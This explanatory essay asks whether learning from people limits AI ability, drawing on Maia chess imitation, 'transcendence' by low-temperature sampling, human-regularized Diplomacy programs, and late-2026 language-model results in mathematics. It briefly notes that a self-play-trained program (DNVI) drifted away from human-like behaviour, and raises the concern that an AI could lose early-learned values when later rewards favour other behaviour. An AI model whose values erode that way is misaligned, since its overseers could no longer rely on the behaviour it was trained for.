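AlphaGo Zero could learn Go by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who won each game. No similar rule determines whether someone has been kind, so an AI that learned only by playing against itself would have no way to find out what people value. AlphaGo Zero's method is therefore not an alternative to learning values from people.

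### A program that copies human mistakes

Maia is a chess program designed to choose the move a person would make, even a bad one. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe nine versions, each trained on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The weakest group of players had ratings of about 1100 and the strongest about 1900, on a site where the average was 1525.

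At their best, Maia's versions matched 51–53% of human moves. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, matched 33–41%, and Leela, an open-source program that learns from self-play, matched at most 46%. Maia was also better at predicting blunders. Twelve million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play, so Maia's modest level doesn't come from a shortage of games. Its training rewards only predicting the move a person played, even when a better one exists.

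People usually make a chess program beatable by limiting how far ahead it looks, which weakens its play without making it more human. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish in this way, the shallow versions weren't especially good at predicting weak players' moves, and the stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. Limited computation is one of the three human limits that Griffiths describes. Imposing it on Stockfish wasn't enough to reproduce human errors, which Maia reproduced by copying human play.

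Later versions copy people more closely. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, the best result so far according to *CHSM8* (2026). *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that Maia-2 uses a single network for all skill levels and takes the players' ratings as an input. The same network can therefore choose a different move in the same position when only the rating changes. So a beginner's mistake by Maia-2 doesn't prove that the network can't play better. A language model that repeats a common human error might likewise avoid it when the prompt calls for an expert.

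### When an imitator beats its teachers

Programs that imitate people may play better or worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest versions of the chess program Maia seem to outplay the players they learned from. The strongest version, which learned from players rated 1900–1999, seems to play worse than they do in all but the fastest games. In Go, programs that only copied top players have reached no higher than the middle of expert level.

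In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out one way an imitator can beat every player it learned from. They trained networks on written records of online chess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The training data included only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. A network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than the players it learned from.

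The improvement depends on how the network picks a move. A perfect imitator gives each move the same probability as its teachers do on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it draws moves at random with those probabilities, it can't do better than the best teacher. But engineers can lower a setting called the temperature, which makes the network favour the most likely move. Near zero, the network almost always plays the move its teachers chose most often.

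Suppose 40% of players find the only good move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. Each blunder gets 10% of the vote, so the good move wins even though most players missed it. But if the other 60% all make the same blunder, that blunder wins.

A cognitive bias is more like a shared blunder than a personal slip. Personal slips cancel out, but anchoring pushes most people's estimates in the same direction, so a vote would preserve it and might make it more consistent. Averaging can therefore make a model better than the people it learned from while leaving it with every bias they share.

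The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the share of positions in which the 1000-rated network found the best move from 23% to 30%. It increased the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, as expected if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. Players' choices in common positions were indeed more alike when the limit was higher. They also point out that removing mistakes isn't the same as finding ideas no expert could have had.

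Imitators may have other ways to outperform the people they learn from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing errors from skill selection and skill generalization. A model might answer each question as the most suitable expert would, or combine knowledge spread across several experts. The paper studied this with simulated experts who each knew different things, and found that several kinds of variety in the training data helped. Human writing is extremely varied, and no person has read more than a tiny part of it.

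### Staying close to human play while trying to win

A program can also look ahead for better moves while staying close to what people do. Jacob and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from the payoff whenever the program departs from human play. Once the payoff of each move is known, the best compromise is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

Here *τ*(*a*) is how often people make move *a* in that position, *u*(*a*) is the payoff, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people play A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and B's payoff is higher by 1. The program plays B about 12% of the time if *λ* is 5, 23% if it is 1, and 94% if it is 0.2. Lowering *λ* shifts the program from copying people to playing to win.

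The formula also predicts how human examples could limit the program. If people never make a certain move, *τ* is zero and the program never makes it either, however good it is. If people make it once in a million times, then at *λ* = 0.2 it has to be worth about 2.8 more than their usual move before the program is equally likely to choose it. So a program with a weak penalty can easily choose the better of two familiar moves, but it may still miss an unfamiliar one.

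Jacob and colleagues tested the method in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players reveal their moves at once and can hardly win without help from one another, but in the test version they couldn't exchange messages. With *λ* = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With *λ* = 0.001, which pulled it only slightly towards human play, it scored about 5% more than programs that searched without any penalty, and predicted human moves about 6% better.

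In chess and Go, a similar search beat the imitating network in more than 85% of games and also made the program more human-like. The strongest Maia matched 53.2% of the moves of players at its own level without search and 54.3% with it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia much less human-like, but their search gave less weight to the human network's suggestions. Strong players look ahead, so a program that never does can't copy them very well. *Matilda* (2026) extends this idea to players rated above 2500 by letting the human-like network guide a search.

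### Why self-play isn't enough among people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why copying people can help a program win, and why the lesson from Go doesn't carry over. In a balanced contest between two players, a program can use self-play alone to learn a strategy that won't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. When players need to cooperate, many different conventions can work, and a program that practises with copies of itself will probably settle on ones that people don't use. A program that learned to communicate this way, for example, would almost certainly not speak English.

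Four programs took part in 200 test games of Diplomacy, each with one program and six people. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Program | How it learned | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 3 | 26% |
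| BRBot | Practice against a fixed imitation of human players | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 32 | 13% |

An equal share of the points would be about 14%. Each program played only 50 games, and the standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the results can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

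DORA's method had already reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data. It struggled in the full game because it didn't play as the other players expected. For an AI that has to work with people, learning from them can therefore raise its ability as well as limit it.

A related program, DNVI, first imitated human games and then trained by self-play without a penalty. Its play became less like human play as training continued. Against a mixture of other programs it averaged 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. This fits Byrnes's expectation that an AI will gradually lose what it learned early if later rewards favor different behavior.

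Diplodocus also models other players as keeping closer to human habits than it does. It does most of its planning with a range of values of *λ* for everyone, then chooses its own move with a very small *λ*. It can therefore predict a human mistake without making it. But none of this makes it care about anyone, and it can use its knowledge of its neighbours' habits to cooperate or to attack.

Shapira and colleagues' formula for training on human ratings has the same form, with their *β* in place of 1/*λ* and the original language model in place of the human players. A developer who strengthens the penalty keeps the model closer to the text it learned from and preserves more of whatever knowledge and biases it picked up there.

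The reward in Diplomacy comes from the rules of the game, whereas the reward in the other case comes from people's judgements, which can cap performance. If raters can't tell a brilliant answer from a merely good one, training won't favour the brilliant one. People can often recognise a feat they couldn't perform, as with the robot's backflip, but a proof that no rater could follow would get no more reward than a plausible mistake.

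### Language models that pass the best mathematicians

By late 2026, language models had surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard unpublished problems, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved only six of the 48 problems in a single run. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. But unless that split has changed a great deal, Astra's score means it also solved nearly all the problems OpenAI had never seen.

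Open problems are better evidence, because there was no existing answer for a model to copy. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in early December that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open mathematical problems in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

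These systems learned from human text. If learning from people always held an AI to the level of the best person, they couldn't have done this.

Human ideas are still visible in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometrical space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two open problems that "could not be farther apart". A vote among mathematicians is unlikely to have suggested it for either problem. Using a known idea in an unexpected place looks more like skill generalization than the removal of mistakes.

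The models also have far more time than any mathematician. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems. A person who spent a month on each problem would need more than 300 years to try them all. The average result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber ordinarily gets. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs, so the models didn't succeed mainly by testing one case after another. But part of their advantage may come from escaping human limits on time and computation rather than from better ideas.

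### What produced the mathematical skill

Today's models probably owe much of their mathematical skill to practice with automatic checking, so that skill is not enough to show that a human-like upbringing imposes no ceiling. In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can often check an answer without asking anyone. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. Developers can reward a model whenever its answer passes such a check, and the model can then improve beyond anything its teachers could demonstrate, as AlphaGo did in its second stage.

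OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and credits research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That list suggests that alignment is a separate part of the training. If so, the training is close to the approach Aydin and colleagues object to, in which developers build a model's abilities and then shape its character. Astra's success would then show that a model trained this way can be both capable and aligned, but not what would happen if its skills and values developed together in a single upbringing.

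Nobody has trained a capable model in an entirely human-like way. Aydin and colleagues trained no model, and the simulated agents that shared food were far too simple to count as capable models. Current language models learned from human writing and human approval, without a childhood or hunger, so their results provide very little evidence about whether the kind of social drives Byrnes wants to copy would limit an AI's performance.

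The results may also not extend to work that no program can check, such as giving moral advice or comforting a grieving person. Without an equivalent of Lean for this work, developers have to rely on human judgement. A model's skill may then stay closer to what its raters can recognise, and it would be hard to tell if it had gone further.

A model can seem to hit a limit for reasons unrelated to its values, even in tests with clear answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though the median person is a much lower standard than the best person.

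Astra's computer security results suggest a different kind of dependence on people. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze reports that its score fell to 39% when the test was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt test may have been harder, but Astra may also have relied on vulnerabilities that people had already found and written about.

### What value training costs in ability

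Training in values could make a model less capable without holding it to a human level. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so alignment training can't have lowered its score by more than 2.4 percentage points. The loss could be much larger on harder problems. OpenAI's model produced results for only about 9% of the open problems it tried, and without value training, it might have solved more of them, or fewer.

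Experiments with smaller models have had mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training could make models less accurate, and the finished model was far easier to mislead than the base model in four of Gupta and colleagues' five model families. But instruction training almost removed the Salamandra models' preference for the first option in a list, which should help them answer correctly. Only the warmth training targeted anything like a value. The other experiments measured the effects of later training in general.

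Games give clearer measurements, although they concern human habits and not values. AlphaGo Master, which used human games, was 327 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. In the Diplomacy tournament, measured on a separate Elo scale, Diplodocus-High used human guidance and was 201 points stronger than DORA, which did not use it. Human guidance went with weaker play in Go, where only beating the opponent mattered, and with stronger play in Diplomacy, where the program also needed other players' cooperation. An AI that works among people will often need their cooperation too.

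Some apparent losses of ability are refusals. If a model refuses to break into a computer and the test counts this as a failure, its score falls even if it is able to do it. Similarly, a Diplomacy player that never attacks an ally may win less often than one that does. It would lose those extra games because of its values rather than a lack of skill, and most people who want an AI to have values would accept that.

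In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same checkable problems, give only one copy training in values, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. They would also have to retest that copy's values at the end, because DNVI played less like humans once it was rewarded only for winning.
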